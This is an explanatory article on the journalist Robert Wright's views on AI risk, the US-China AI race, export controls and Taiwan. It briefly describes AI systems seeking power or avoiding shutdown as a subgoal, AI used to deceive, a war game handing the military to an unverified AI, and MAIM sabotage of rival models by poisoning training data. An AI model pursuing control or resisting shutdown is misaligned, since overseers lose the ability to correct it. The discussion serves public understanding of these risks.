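# Robert Wright on AI existential risk and his place among AI safety commentators

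## Wright's views on AI before The God Test, 1983 to 2024

Robert Wright is an American journalist and author who has written about science, technology, religion and foreign policy since the early 1980s. He publishes the NonZero Newsletter, hosts the Nonzero podcast, and in June 2026 published *The God Test*, a book about artificial intelligence. In *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today*, he told the podcast host Liron Shapira that he puts the chance of human extinction within a century at about 5%, though he thinks an unprecedented catastrophe short of extinction may be more likely than not. He came to the subject through evolutionary psychology and a long-standing interest in why nations succeed or fail at cooperating.

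Wright has worked at *The New Republic*, *Time* and *The Atlantic*. His book *The Moral Animal* brought evolutionary psychology (the study of the mind as a product of natural selection) to a wide readership. He also wrote *The Evolution of God*, which was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize, and *Why Buddhism Is True*. He has taught at Princeton and the University of Pennsylvania, and is now visiting professor of science and religion at Union Theological Seminary in New York, according to Skeptic's *Are We Building a God?* In 2005 he co-founded Bloggingheads.tv, a site for video conversations between writers and scholars.

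The idea Wright brings to AI comes from *Nonzero* (2000). In a non-zero-sum situation, both sides can gain, as trading partners do, or both can lose, as two countries would in a nuclear war. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI*, sums up the book's thesis as the claim that such encounters have largely shaped human history. Technologies such as ships and telegraph lines create more of these encounters by connecting people who previously had no means of helping or harming each other. In an interview for Audible's *Robert Wright wrestles with the magnitude—and morality—of AI*, Wright said that technologies had drawn people into larger and larger webs, and that some moral progress had come with this, despite backsliding, as people grew more willing to acknowledge the humanity of other groups.

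The theory doesn't guarantee a good result. Two countries may fail to act on a shared interest because each misreads the other or doesn't trust the other to keep a bargain. So Wright puts great weight on cognitive empathy, which means understanding how another party sees a situation without necessarily sharing its feelings or approving of it. *The God We Deserve*, Nathan Labenz's interview with Wright on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, presents it as the skill that lets adversaries play non-zero-sum games well.

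### The dangers and the camps

Misuse means that people do harm with AI, whether maliciously, recklessly or negligently. The usual example is a terrorist who designs a virus with a chatbot's help. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, and a "rogue AI" is a system that acts on such goals against human wishes. Rozenshtein and Wright (2026) discussed both kinds of risk in *Scaling Laws*, and Wright added a worry that belongs to neither. He said that fast change could destabilise society by upsetting jobs, friendships, romance and family life at roughly the same time, even if people adapted in the end.

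Existential risk is defined by the size of a disaster rather than its cause. It covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Either misuse or misalignment could in principle cause such a disaster.

People who think AI is likely to kill or disempower humanity are commonly called "doomers", a label some of them have adopted. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible with little regulation. Wright told Audible that doomers and accelerationists stand at opposite ends of an "awe spectrum", but that both grasp how big a development AI is. He thinks the people who feel no awe at all are the ones who miss this. China hawks favour confronting or containing China, which in AI usually means keeping a lead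 over it and restricting chip exports. They hold differing views on AI risk. Rozenshtein and Wright both consider Dario Amodei, who runs the safety-minded AI company Anthropic, a China hawk.

### From Hinton to GPT-4

Wright first encountered the AI field in 1983, while researching an article for *The Wilson Quarterly*. One of Geoffrey Hinton's colleagues told him that Hinton was the man to see if he wanted to "hear the gospel about neural networks", Wright recalled to The Cognitive Revolution. Most AI researchers then hoped to make machines reason by manipulating symbols. Hinton wanted to build networks of many simple units, modelled loosely on brain cells, in which the pattern of connections would determine the output. Wright noticed plenty of optimism about the method but no sign that Hinton was thinking about its effects on society.

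In the article, which appeared in the Winter 1984 issue, Wright described a network in which each unit stood for one sense of one word, so that "throw" had a unit for hurling a ball and another for hosting a party. Somebody would have to put those meanings in. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, calls this picture backwards. A large language model is given no definitions. It learns by predicting the next word in a vast body of text and adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. Each word has its own string of numbers, called a vector, and by the end of training these vectors capture much of what the words mean.

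The mistake was respectable, since the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose proposal introduced the term "artificial intelligence", had conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. A psychologist who had collaborated with Hinton had also put forward the model in Wright's article. Wright doubts that even Hinton saw the whole picture in 1983. He now concludes from the episode that abilities can emerge from training without anyone designing them, so the builders cannot list in advance what a system will be able to do. That is a good reason to expect surprises, but they need not be dangerous, and for a long time Wright doubted that they would be.

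In 1996 Wright wrote a cover story for *Time* after the first match between the chess champion Garry Kasparov and IBM's computer Deep Blue. He found the machine's reliance on brute force so dull that he made the piece about consciousness. In 2010 he had Yudkowsky on his video show. Yudkowsky was by then moving from enthusiasm about superintelligence to dread of it, and Wright asked him why an AI would seek power at all. In the Darwinian account, humans seek power because ancestors who won status and control tended to leave more descendants, and a machine has no such evolutionary history.

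The usual answer is that more money, more computing power and protection from being switched off would help a capable system achieve almost any ambitious goal. A system that plans well could therefore seek control as a means, even if nobody gave it control as a goal. Hinton described control to Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, as "a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals", and said nobody knew how to keep AIs from wanting it. This answer refutes the idea that only natural selection could produce a drive for power, but it doesn't settle how often real systems will reason their way to one, or whether training can stop them.

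Wright told Shapira that the conversation had been too short for Yudkowsky to convince him and that he had found his guest annoying. (By 2026 he had decided that he could no longer dismiss Yudkowsky's arguments.) He reissued the recording as *Golden Oldie* on Robert Wright's Nonzero in April 2023. That May, in NonZero Newsletter's *Is AI Anxiety Overblown?* (2023), he and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed, among other topics, how an AI would take over and whether it would "even want to".

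By then, the technology had changed Wright's expectations about AI. ChatGPT impressed him at the end of 2022, and GPT-4 astonished him a few months later. Lichtenberg reports that Wright was under contract at the time for a different book, on cognitive empathy, and tested GPT-4 on the subject. He described a teacher humiliating a student in front of the class and asked how a classmate attracted to the student's girlfriend would feel. The answer was schadenfreude, because the girlfriend might now reconsider the relationship.

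One apt answer is weak evidence, but Wright also cites the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski, who found that GPT-4 correctly answered 95% of classic test questions about other people's mental states, compared with 40% for GPT-3. Because the questions are classics, the models may have seen them in their training text, so the scores may overstate their ability. Still, nobody had set out to build the skill, which repeated the lesson of 1984. Cognitive empathy was a favourite idea of Wright's because it could help rivals find bargains that suit both sides, but a machine that can model minds is also better placed to deceive and persuade.

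Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and began to warn publicly about AI. The news prompted Wright to revisit his old article and a lecture Hinton had given in 2018, and he opens *The God Test* with Hinton's change from evangelist to worrier. Wright was already alarmed before Hinton's warning. When he launched the paid version of his newsletter in January 2021, he called its mission the "Apocalypse Aversion Project" and counted AI among the near-term perils. Some weeks before Hinton spoke out, Wright (2023), in *Earthling*, pointed readers to his essay "Ok, it's time to freak out about AI". He also complained that American companies would invoke a race with China whenever anyone proposed to slow down.

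### The extinction statement and a second cold war

At the end of May 2023, Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 22-word statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and two co-authors objected that such language "implies an autonomous rogue agent". They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's assistance was far more likely to do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and much sooner.

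Narayanan and his co-authors had ranked two causes of harm by probability and timing. "That's probably true," Wright (2023) replied on 2 June in *Are AI luminaries too freaked out by their creation?* He could picture people sending out armies of robot hackers to disable power grids or satellites, or armies of social media bots to enrage the other political tribe. But he added that a rogue human might use AI to engineer a virus that killed everyone, so the likelier culprit, the human, is not necessarily the less destructive one. A reader can therefore accept the ranking and still fear extinction.

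In June 2023, Wright also made a case for caution that did not depend on a rogue AI. Even if AI posed no extinction risk, he wrote, its bad consequences would add up to a very big risk, and governing it would take inventive new national and international laws. The physicist Max Tegmark had compared AI to an asteroid on course for Earth. Wright preferred to compare it to a storm that reaches every nation, "roiling the social fabric" and shaking major institutions. This might not be an existential threat, he allowed, but it was "enough to make you want to press pause". His argument depends on the combined size of these harms, which he did not try to estimate. He also did not yet say what a pause would cover or what would end it.

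Days later, *The Washington Post* ran another of Wright's essays, *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (Wright, 2023), on the international side of the problem. It began with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had told a Senate hearing that AI could "go quite wrong" and had earlier described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Altman wanted federal licences for the most powerful systems, but Wright thought such domestic rules were too small for the problem. He called for a change in foreign policy as large as the one that followed George Kennan's 1947 article on containing the Soviet Union, but towards engagement with the rival.

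The *Post* version, which survives in summary as Wright (2023), in *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI*, lists what he thought AI "pretty much guaranteed" to do within a few years, whatever its eventual benefits:

- cause big waves of unemployment;
- give online partisans powerful new ways to stoke tribal conflict;
- give malicious hackers more potent tools;
- equip "mind hackers", people who draw the vulnerable into dark worlds for malign purposes.

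All of these except unemployment are forms of misuse. Wright gave no numbers for any of them, which makes the list harder to check.

Wright's main claim, posed as a question, was that AI might be so momentous that it, rather than "Cold War II", should be the organising principle of American foreign policy. He reasoned that rules on AI would have to be international, with intrusive monitoring and regular revision, and that governments would be unlikely to grant an enemy such access. He concluded that the United States should first reduce the enmity. In support, he cited Hinton, whose "one hope" was that Washington and Beijing would see that they faced the same danger, as the Americans and Soviets had when they agreed to limit nuclear arms.

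The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while they remained rivals, which suggests that a narrow deal can come before a general reconciliation. This precedent is a problem for Wright, who has to argue that AI is harder to inspect than missiles. Much of his later case on China depends on whether that is true.

That August he read the opposite view in a *Foreign Affairs* article by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. He mostly praised it in NonZero Newsletter's *AI enlightenment is dawning*. He admired Bremmer and Suleyman's frankness about how hard regulation would be and their willingness to imagine the United States and China cooperating against proliferation, even by using "interventionist cybertools". He was less comfortable with giving AI companies quasi-governmental status in some forums, but thought the idea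 worth considering.

Wright's biggest complaint about Bremmer and Suleyman's plan was that it was "not radical enough". They hoped the two countries would cooperate on AI while remaining adversaries, but they also held that governance must be "watertight everywhere" because a single defector could undo it. Wright argued that, if so, cooperation on AI matters far more than the issues that divide the two countries, and both governments ought to give those issues lower priority and seek a broad détente. That inference is fair if governance must be watertight, but imperfect rules may still prevent many disasters, and anyone who thinks so can accept the limited deal and keep the rivalry. Wright's essay also left it unclear what would persuade Beijing, beyond suggesting that the same logic applied there.

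In *Chances of averting apocalypse rise!*, a September piece about Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave*, Wright (2023) called himself agnostic about takeover by a superintelligence and said that more immediate dangers deserved the attention in any event. He ranked AI and biotechnology as the top perils, above nuclear weapons, because they spread easily and a small group or even one person could do enormous damage with them. He thought containing them was possible in principle, but in practice only if people gave the problem "massively more attention and commitment".

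### The dispute with Marc Andreessen

Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, had by then written two essays that accelerationists embraced, "Why AI Will Save the World" and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". On jobs, he argued that people have predicted for hundreds of years that machines would put them out of work. In the 2000s they feared outsourcing and in the 2010s automation, and many pundits and executives said that mass unemployment was near. Yet by late 2019, Andreessen wrote, "the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever in history". This fits ordinary economics, because a machine that makes goods cheaper leaves buyers with money for other things, which somebody has to produce. On this argument, regulators need a strong reason to act now on a fear that has so often proved wrong, and by slowing growth they would forfeit its gains.

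In *Marc Andreessen's Mindless Techno-optimism*, published in April 2024, Wright (2024) first criticized the use of global job totals as evidence that fears about outsourcing were wrong. The fear was that jobs would leave high-wage countries such as the United States for low-wage ones such as China, which a global total cannot test. If one country loses two million factory jobs and another gains five million, the total rises by three million even though workers in the first country have lost their livelihoods. Wright added that global figures also mislead about automation, because replacing workers saves the most money where wages are high, so the losses are concentrated in richer countries. He noted that economists broadly agree that outsourcing hurt many American workers, and that many economists blame automation even more.

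Wright's logic is plainly right, though he has shown only that Andreessen chose the wrong number. Unemployment in the United States was near a fifty-year low at the end of 2019, which is better evidence against the prediction of mass unemployment in America itself. It is not evidence against Wright's narrower claim, since a low national rate is compatible with ruined factory towns and with people who found new work at worse pay.

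Wright then called himself "pretty pro-technology" and a supporter of trade, and he granted that both raise total prosperity in the long run, but he argued that political harm can come first. He said that lost factory work helped elect Donald Trump, and that the populist revolt behind Trump culminated in the storming of the US Capitol. A later rise in average income does not undo that kind of constitutional damage. And if the disruption is large enough, the long run "could take a very long time to materialize". The link between factory closures and the Capitol is the least supported step in the argument, since Wright asserts it in a few lines and many other things fed that revolt. But he needs only the weaker claim that economic shocks can do lasting political harm, which Andreessen's job totals do not address.

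Wright called his alternative a "techno-realist manifesto, or at least a start on one". He wanted AI to unfold fully, but not "too fast, with too little reflection and guidance". He saw no way to slow it without government intervention, and thought governments around the world would eventually have to coordinate that intervention. In a postscript, he acknowledged that Andreessen had more specific arguments about AI and left them for a later issue. The manifesto's argument does not depend on whether an AI would ever want power. Wright was still asking that question the following month, when Shapira, a doomer, appeared on the Robert Wright's Nonzero podcast episode *In Defense of AI Doomerism* (2024).

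## The argument against racing China, late 2024 to early 2026

Wright had argued since his June 2023 essay in *The Washington Post* that the United States and China would have to govern AI together. By late 2024, much of the American AI world was moving away from this view. Many people who worried about AI, including safety researchers, now wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and withhold the chips it needed to catch up. Wright thinks this race could itself cause a catastrophe, because it could lead two nuclear powers to war even if every AI system did what its makers intended.

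In Thanksgiving week 2024, Wright discussed the AI race with China with Nathan Labenz in the *Cognitive Revolution* episode *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*. Labenz had just returned from a Berkeley conference for AI safety and national security people. He had no polling, but his impression was that large majorities of both groups supported the American export controls, which stop companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Washington has also pressed its allies to restrict their own companies.

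The two men had several explanations for this hawkishness. Labenz passed on a second-hand theory that the surest way to get anything done in Washington, with the parties blocking each other, was to present it as a way to beat China. Wright pointed to money, since executives such as Sam Altman could hope for subsidies if they frightened the government.

Wright also traced it to how fast many people in AI expect the technology to advance. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual job as well as a person, and think it could soon start improving itself. Progress might then be so fast that a country a few months ahead would gain complete dominance over the rest, so anyone who believes this will see second place as permanent defeat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued for this scenario at length in the 2024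 essay "Situational Awareness". Labenz said there was no consensus that takeoff would be so sudden, but that nearly everyone at the conference took the possibility seriously.

That fear also depends on what China would do if it won. Wright said he saw no good evidence that Beijing wants to impose its form of government on other countries. In his view, it does business with anybody, and Americans who think otherwise are projecting their own country's habit of trying to remake others. He may be right about China's record, but no government has yet held the kind of advantage the hawks have in mind, so the record is limited evidence of how China would use one. A country can also strengthen authoritarian rule abroad without demanding it, such as by selling surveillance technology to governments that want it.

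Wright's main complaint was that the hawks rarely considered the harms of racing. A race leaves less time for safety tests, makes each side more secretive and speeds up the social disruption he already feared. Labenz had just seen some of these harms arise in a war game at the conference. In the four-hour game, set in 2027, players acted as the US president, Congress, OpenAI and its competitors. One player acted as the AI systems and secretly rolled dice to determine whether they were benign.

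Labenz played the safety teams and demanded a speed limit on development. The OpenAI player refused because of China. (In *But China!*, a later podcast interview, Kuo says Wright thinks "But China!" is the talking point most likely to lead people astray.) China's leaders, slightly behind in the race and short of chips, saw their options running out, and a war began over Taiwan. The players had given America roughly even odds of winning. The president then gave the AI control of the military, the AI won the war, and China accepted a face-saving peace. The players learned only afterwards that the AI had been benign.

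The game illustrates how rivalry and misalignment can combine. The president, afraid of losing a war, handed the armed forces to a system that nobody had been able to verify. The game is not a forecast, since it lasted only four hours and its designers assumed a fast takeoff.

### Mutually assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* that mutual fear might restrain the race. They argued that a government that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence has a strong reason to wreck the project before it succeeds. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and use the system to dominate other countries. Either outcome would threaten the first government's survival.

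It would also have the means. Its spies could find out what the rival was building, and its agents could then degrade the model by corrupting the training data or tampering with the model itself. If that failed, hackers could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort the government could fire missiles at the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought these attacks would be very hard to prevent. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

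If every government knows this, none should dare to rush for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors called the standoff "mutually assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutually assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the attacker would be destroyed in return. They believed MAIM already described the situation between the AI superpowers. To maintain it, they said, governments should tell each other which steps would lead to which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection for a rival to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

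Wright interviewed Hendrycks about the paper and released the conversation on the day the paper came out. In the accompanying essay, *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction (Robert Wright & Dan Hendrycks)*, he objected that the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down because "the rules of the game are fuzzier". A nuclear launch is a definite event that both sides understand, but it is less clear how large a lead in AI, or which training run, would justify an attack, so each government has to guess what the other would find intolerable.

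Wright thinks governments are bad at such guesses. He suspected that China found the chip restrictions, which all three of the paper's authors supported, more threatening than American officials realised. For MAIM to keep the peace, misunderstandings like this would have to be rare, and Washington would have to be consistently good at cognitive empathy, which Wright thinks it has historically been very bad at. In April 2026, he added in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one* (Wright, 2026) that a government can see where a missile came from, but the source of a cyberattack is generally unclear. One power might mistake a computer failure for the start of an attack and strike back at a country that had done nothing.

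*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that if companies make their projects very resistant to hacking and sabotage, a rival can deter them only by threatening missile strikes. Better security has benefits, such as keeping powerful models away from thieves, but it would leave rivals with only the options most likely to start a war.

Wright and Hendrycks's team agree on more than his objection to their paper suggests. Hendrycks and his co-authors opposed a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China would not sit idle while America built it. Like Wright, they cited as a precedent the 1972 treaty in which Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences and so stayed vulnerable to each other. They disagree with Wright about what should come first. They considered a voluntary halt ineffective without verification, and expected the threat of sabotage to give governments the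 leverage to demand inspections. Wright wants the two countries to reduce the sense of threat first, since a government that expects sabotage has good reason to keep inspectors out. Neither side has shown that its order would work. But the paper's own conditions for stability include inspections and clearly communicated red lines, which supports Wright's claim that fear alone will not produce stability.

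### Taiwan's chip factories

Wright's most specific argument concerns Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and where the company TSMC makes the world's most advanced AI chips. A few years ago both China and the West were buying these chips. This gave China one more reason not to invade, because a war would almost certainly have cut off supply to both. Fighting could ruin the factories, American forces could bomb them while retreating, or the foreign companies that supply the machinery could stop servicing it.

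Wright argues that export controls have removed most of that reason. China can no longer buy the best chips except through a kind of black market, so it would lose much less if the factories stopped. He told Labenz that the controls had also pushed China to build up its own chip industry. He thought that before long China might come out of such a war better supplied than the West with chips one grade below the best, such as those in smartphones.

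Wright then applied the logic of MAIM. He argued that if the United States seemed to be nearing AGI well ahead of China, disabling the factories could become one of Beijing's aims in a war rather than only a tolerable side effect. By April 2026 he was citing an estimated seven-month American lead. He wrote that if the lead lasted or grew while AI approached the power to confer "utter dominance", China's incentive to strike first would grow too.

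The first step is sound, because a country that would lose less from a war has less reason to avoid one. But China would still have other reasons to avoid a war over Taiwan. Labenz pointed out that it would also interrupt the supply of the many ordinary chips that Taiwan makes for cars and other goods. Wright himself mentioned the sanctions that would follow an invasion and the weakness of China's economy. He has identified a real drawback of the controls, but he has not shown that it is large compared with the other things Beijing would consider.

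The second step depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Labenz recalled that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had asked why TSMC was still there if Chinese leaders shared American executives' views about how soon powerful AI would arrive. Mowshowitz answered that they did not yet believe it in their gut. This counts against an imminent attack, but it offers little reassurance because leaders can change their minds. Wright doubts that there will be a single threshold beyond which whoever is ahead wins everything, but his argument doesn't require one, because a frightened government could attack if it merely believed that such a threshold existed.

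He complained that foreign policy experts hardly discussed any of this. Labenz had heard it in AI circles, but only from a minority.

### Amodei's strategy for the democracies

Wright has criticised Dario Amodei of Anthropic more closely than any other hawk. In the 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share in AI's benefits to countries that supported it (the carrot). The coalition would isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off agreeing to "give up competing with democracies", a phrase quoted in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*.

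Wright told Labenz that this was alarmingly vague, since it left unclear whether China could go on competing economically. Labenz wondered whether the Chinese government was meant to survive the deal. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, the physicist who had compared AI to an asteroid, called the same strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests.

Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words published on 26 January 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. He fears autocracies so much because today's dictators need people to carry out their orders, people sometimes refuse, and AI could remove that limit. He also fears that a government with a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could overpower its neighbours. Nuclear weapons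 might not stop it, he argues, because AI might find ways to track submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. He adds that whoever leads might keep pulling away, since each generation of AI can help design the next.

So he would not sell advanced chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, and he would have democracies "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. But he thought democracies should not use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens, and should approach fully autonomous weapons with great caution. He also wanted an international taboo on the worst abuses.

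A month later, two of these limits led to a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Anthropic's technology. Amodei insisted on explicit guarantees against fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. When he refused to back down, the Trump administration said it would stop using Anthropic's products across the government and bar Pentagon contractors from using them in defence work. In the NonZero Newsletter, Wright gave Amodei "great credit for showing some spine" and hoped Anthropic would prevail.

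Wright nevertheless advised readers who dislike militarism not to make a hero of Amodei. He pointed out that Amodei had no objection in principle to fully autonomous weapons and thought only that they were not yet reliable enough. Wright accepted that Amodei's fear of authoritarianism was sincere, but called the China strategy "completely bonkers", partly because it could get American data centres bombed, Taiwan invaded and the world drawn into nuclear war.

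The language is extravagant, but Amodei's own reasoning partly supports the worry. If powerful AI could find nuclear submarines, Chinese planners have reason to fear an American system that could find theirs, and to act before it exists. An announced plan for military superiority gives them both a motive to act and advance warning. Amodei does not explain how the democracies would get safely through the years when their rival can foresee defeat and still prevent it.

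Wright leaves some of Amodei's case unanswered. Amodei argues that even a stable balance between the powers would leave people in autocracies under governments they could never remove. Wright wants the United States to stop trying to change how other countries are ruled. He told Labenz that he finds China's treatment of the Uyghurs horrible, but that America has no leverage over it and that sanctions often hurt the people they are meant to help. These are objections to existing policy, and they don't address how to help people whose government acquires much stronger means of repression.

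### What a lead might buy

In June 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz gave Wright the best case he could for Anthropic's position, while saying that he disliked the plan and its odds. He said researchers might need the help of powerful AI to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The dangerous period would come when AI overtakes human intelligence, and a developer could slow down then to work on safety only if it was well ahead of its competitors. Labenz thought people at Anthropic expected this slowdown to last perhaps three to six months, in 2028 or 2029.

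Amodei makes a similar argument about countries. He thinks AI cannot be stopped, because authoritarian states would carry on if the democracies paused. In his view, denying them chips could slow them for a few years, giving the democracies time to build more carefully and still win.

Wright replied to Labenz that a large lead would tempt China to attack just when the leader hoped to be careful. The plan also assumes that alignment will work out, which nobody can promise. He admitted that reconciliation with China would be difficult too, but thought that anyone who saw how delicate the situation was should want to slow down. This does not fully answer the argument, since Amodei also wants time. Amodei claims that the United States can gain it through export controls without China's consent, which a joint slowdown would require.

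A more damaging objection is that the leader might not use its lead for safety at all. In the week of the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic gave up the core of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had adequate safeguards. The NonZero Newsletter quotes Anthropic's chief scientist as telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Some of those competitors are American, and chip controls on China do not slow them down. Amodei recognises this and proposes common rules for companies within the democracies. Without such rules, competition among the companies could use up whatever time the controls had gained.

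Others defend the controls on security grounds. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, was convinced by Anthropic's model Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, that American cyber security depends on the largest possible lead over China. He wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment. The podcast host Jordan Schneider dismissed dialogue as a solution, arguing that states will always want to hack each other and that the threat, unlike a pandemic, does not endanger everyone. Wright replied that it is very like a pandemic, because if a terrorist group got hold of self-replicating AI hackers, the damage could spread through both countries' power grids and banks. That risk gives the two governments a common interest, though they could act on it and still keep the controls.

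How long the controls delay China depends on how far behind it is, which differs for hardware and models. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity. He also thought powerful AI would very likely arrive within those years, so the delay would cover the period that matters most to him. His estimate needs some caution because he is a leading advocate of the controls.

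China is much closer to the US in models than in chips. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model about nine weeks after OpenAI introduced its own, though Labenz thought OpenAI's was still better. In April 2026 Wright cited an American lead of seven months. The controls may matter more as AI work needs more computing power, but so far a lead of years in chips has come with a lead of only months in models, which leaves little time for the careful work Amodei has in mind.

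Wright expected the controls to spur China's chip industry, which makes the choice even harder. If he is right, China will depend less on Taiwan as its own factories improve, and the buffer will shrink. If he is wrong, the controls will keep working as Amodei intends, but Wright thinks China is most likely to attack if it is far behind in computing power and believes the race will be decisive.

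## The odds and dangers Wright set out in June 2026

Wright thinks AI could go badly in ways other than a war between the United States and China. He described these in *The God Test*, published on 23 June 2026, and in interviews around its release, and he gave rough odds for some of them. Most of the danger he sees falls short of extinction, and he thinks much of it would arise inside the United States.

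### The test and the threshold

The title has several meanings. One is that AI companies may build a superintelligence with the power people have traditionally ascribed to gods, and nobody knows whether it would treat humans well. The main meaning, Wright told Rozenshtein, is that humanity faces the kind of test a god might set. In the Bible, God often offers people salvation on condition that they mend their ways, and Wright thinks AI puts humanity in a similar position. Engineered viruses and self-copying hacking programs cross borders, so countries can control them only by working together, which would require them to fight less and understand their rivals better. Wright is agnostic about whether any god or purpose lies behind this, and leaves most of that question to an appendix.

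Wright (2026), in *The God Test*, calls the arrival of AI a major threshold "in the history of our planet". For more than three billion years, evolution produced intelligence only in living things, and AI is the first nonliving rival to human intelligence. It is arriving as trade and communications draw people into what the French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin called the noosphere, a "brain of brains" whose neurons are human minds. Wright sees this as the latest stage in a long growth of organisation, from cells to animals to societies, and notes that some of the neurons may now be silicon. He expects some form of worldwide coordination to emerge, whether people build it gradually and keep power dispersed, or a coup or an AI imposes it on them.

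Wright also thinks of training a large language model as a kind of natural selection. A child picks up a language quickly because evolution has already equipped the brain for it, while a model has to acquire both the equipment and the language in a few months. He therefore describes neural networks as "machines that invent machines that think". The comparison is loose, since natural selection sorts among many varying organisms and training mostly corrects a single network step by step. But it helps explain why he expects progress to continue, since the same method can develop new abilities from images, sound or any other plentiful data.

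Rozenshtein asked what this cosmic view added to the ordinary opinion that AI may matter as much as fire. Wright replied that it conveys the size of the change and the strength of the forces behind it. His odds don't depend on this view, though, and someone who rejects the idea of a noosphere could still accept everything he says about jobs, politics and deceptive machines.

### What the numbers mean

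Wright gave his estimates to Shapira, who asks every guest for a P(doom), their probability that AI ends in disaster. Wright said people often don't define the question clearly enough and that it needs a time span, and then he answered several versions of it.

| Outcome | Time span | Wright's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total human extinction | 100 years | Probably "closer to 5% than 0" |
| A catastrophe without precedent in the share of humanity killed or suffering, and in how long the suffering lasts | 100 years | He wished he could say less than 50%, but wasn't sure he could |
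| Things getting "really bad" | 10 to 30 years | Above 50% |
| Something worse than the Second World War | 25 years | "Pretty good" chances without a rapid change of course |
| Dystopia | About 8 years | "Disturbingly likely" |

Wright's figures for the next century can be taken as 5% for extinction and 50% for catastrophe. If extinction counts as a catastrophe, disasters that leave survivors make up the other 45 percentage points, or nine-tenths of the danger. Wright gave 50% as something close to a minimum, so on his view their share may be slightly larger.

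An existential disaster must also be permanent, so neither figure is an estimate of existential risk. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population, yet many of the ruined countries were prosperous again within a generation. People might recover from something worse, too. However, a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be an existential disaster even if everyone survived it. Wright has such outcomes in mind, since the book warns of "irreversible dystopia, even catastrophe" (quoted in Publishers Weekly's *The God Test*), but he has not said how much of his 50% would be irreversible.

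One of Wright's answers fits badly with the others, because he seems to have treated a broader question as if it were still about extinction. Shapira asked for the chance that in a century there would be no modern humans "living decent lives at all", and Wright said 4 or 5%. He had just given about the same figure for extinction alone, although Shapira's definition would also cover a few survivors in the ruins or a whole population under a brutal tyranny. Shapira concluded that Wright was offering 19-to-1 odds that humanity would pull through. Wright disagreed, saying that pulling through would mean things were going pretty well, and that they could go horribly without the species dying out.

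The shorter forecasts are harder to interpret because Wright didn't say exactly how bad "really bad" is. If he meant an unprecedented catastrophe, nearly all of the century's danger falls in its first thirty years. "Dystopia" is also vague enough that people in 2034 may disagree about whether he was right. Wright was thinking about his daughters and a granddaughter born five weeks earlier, and he was describing what would happen if people kept paying so little attention. His numbers are therefore a warning about the present course, and he did not derive them from a model or from past cases.

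### From disorder to authoritarian rule

The danger Wright is most confident about does not depend on AI going rogue. He expects the technology to unsettle work, education, family life, romance and mental health at about the same time, while companies and political groups send out persuasive bots in great numbers. He is far from convinced that new jobs will replace those lost. Even if they do, he told Shapira, there will be great turbulence while so many people look for work. A society might cope with any one of these shocks, but Wright thinks that together they will cause "radical destabilization" unless governments slow the technology down and manage it more wisely.

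Wright believes people are readiest to accept an authoritarian leader when events seem to be spinning out of control. A president who wanted to seize power could exploit the chaos, and if it were bad enough there could be a coup. The new rulers would then have AI to help them watch, persuade and control everyone else. He confidently predicts only that conditions will favour such a takeover within several years, not that one will happen.

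Wright thinks racing China could bring authoritarian rule to the United States "through the back door." Amodei and other hawks want to win the race partly to protect democracy from an authoritarian power. But a race brings AI's shocks on faster and gives companies an argument against any rule that would slow them, and Wright considers American politics unstable already. He expects China to cope better because its government will regulate AI more aggressively and, in some respects, more repressively.

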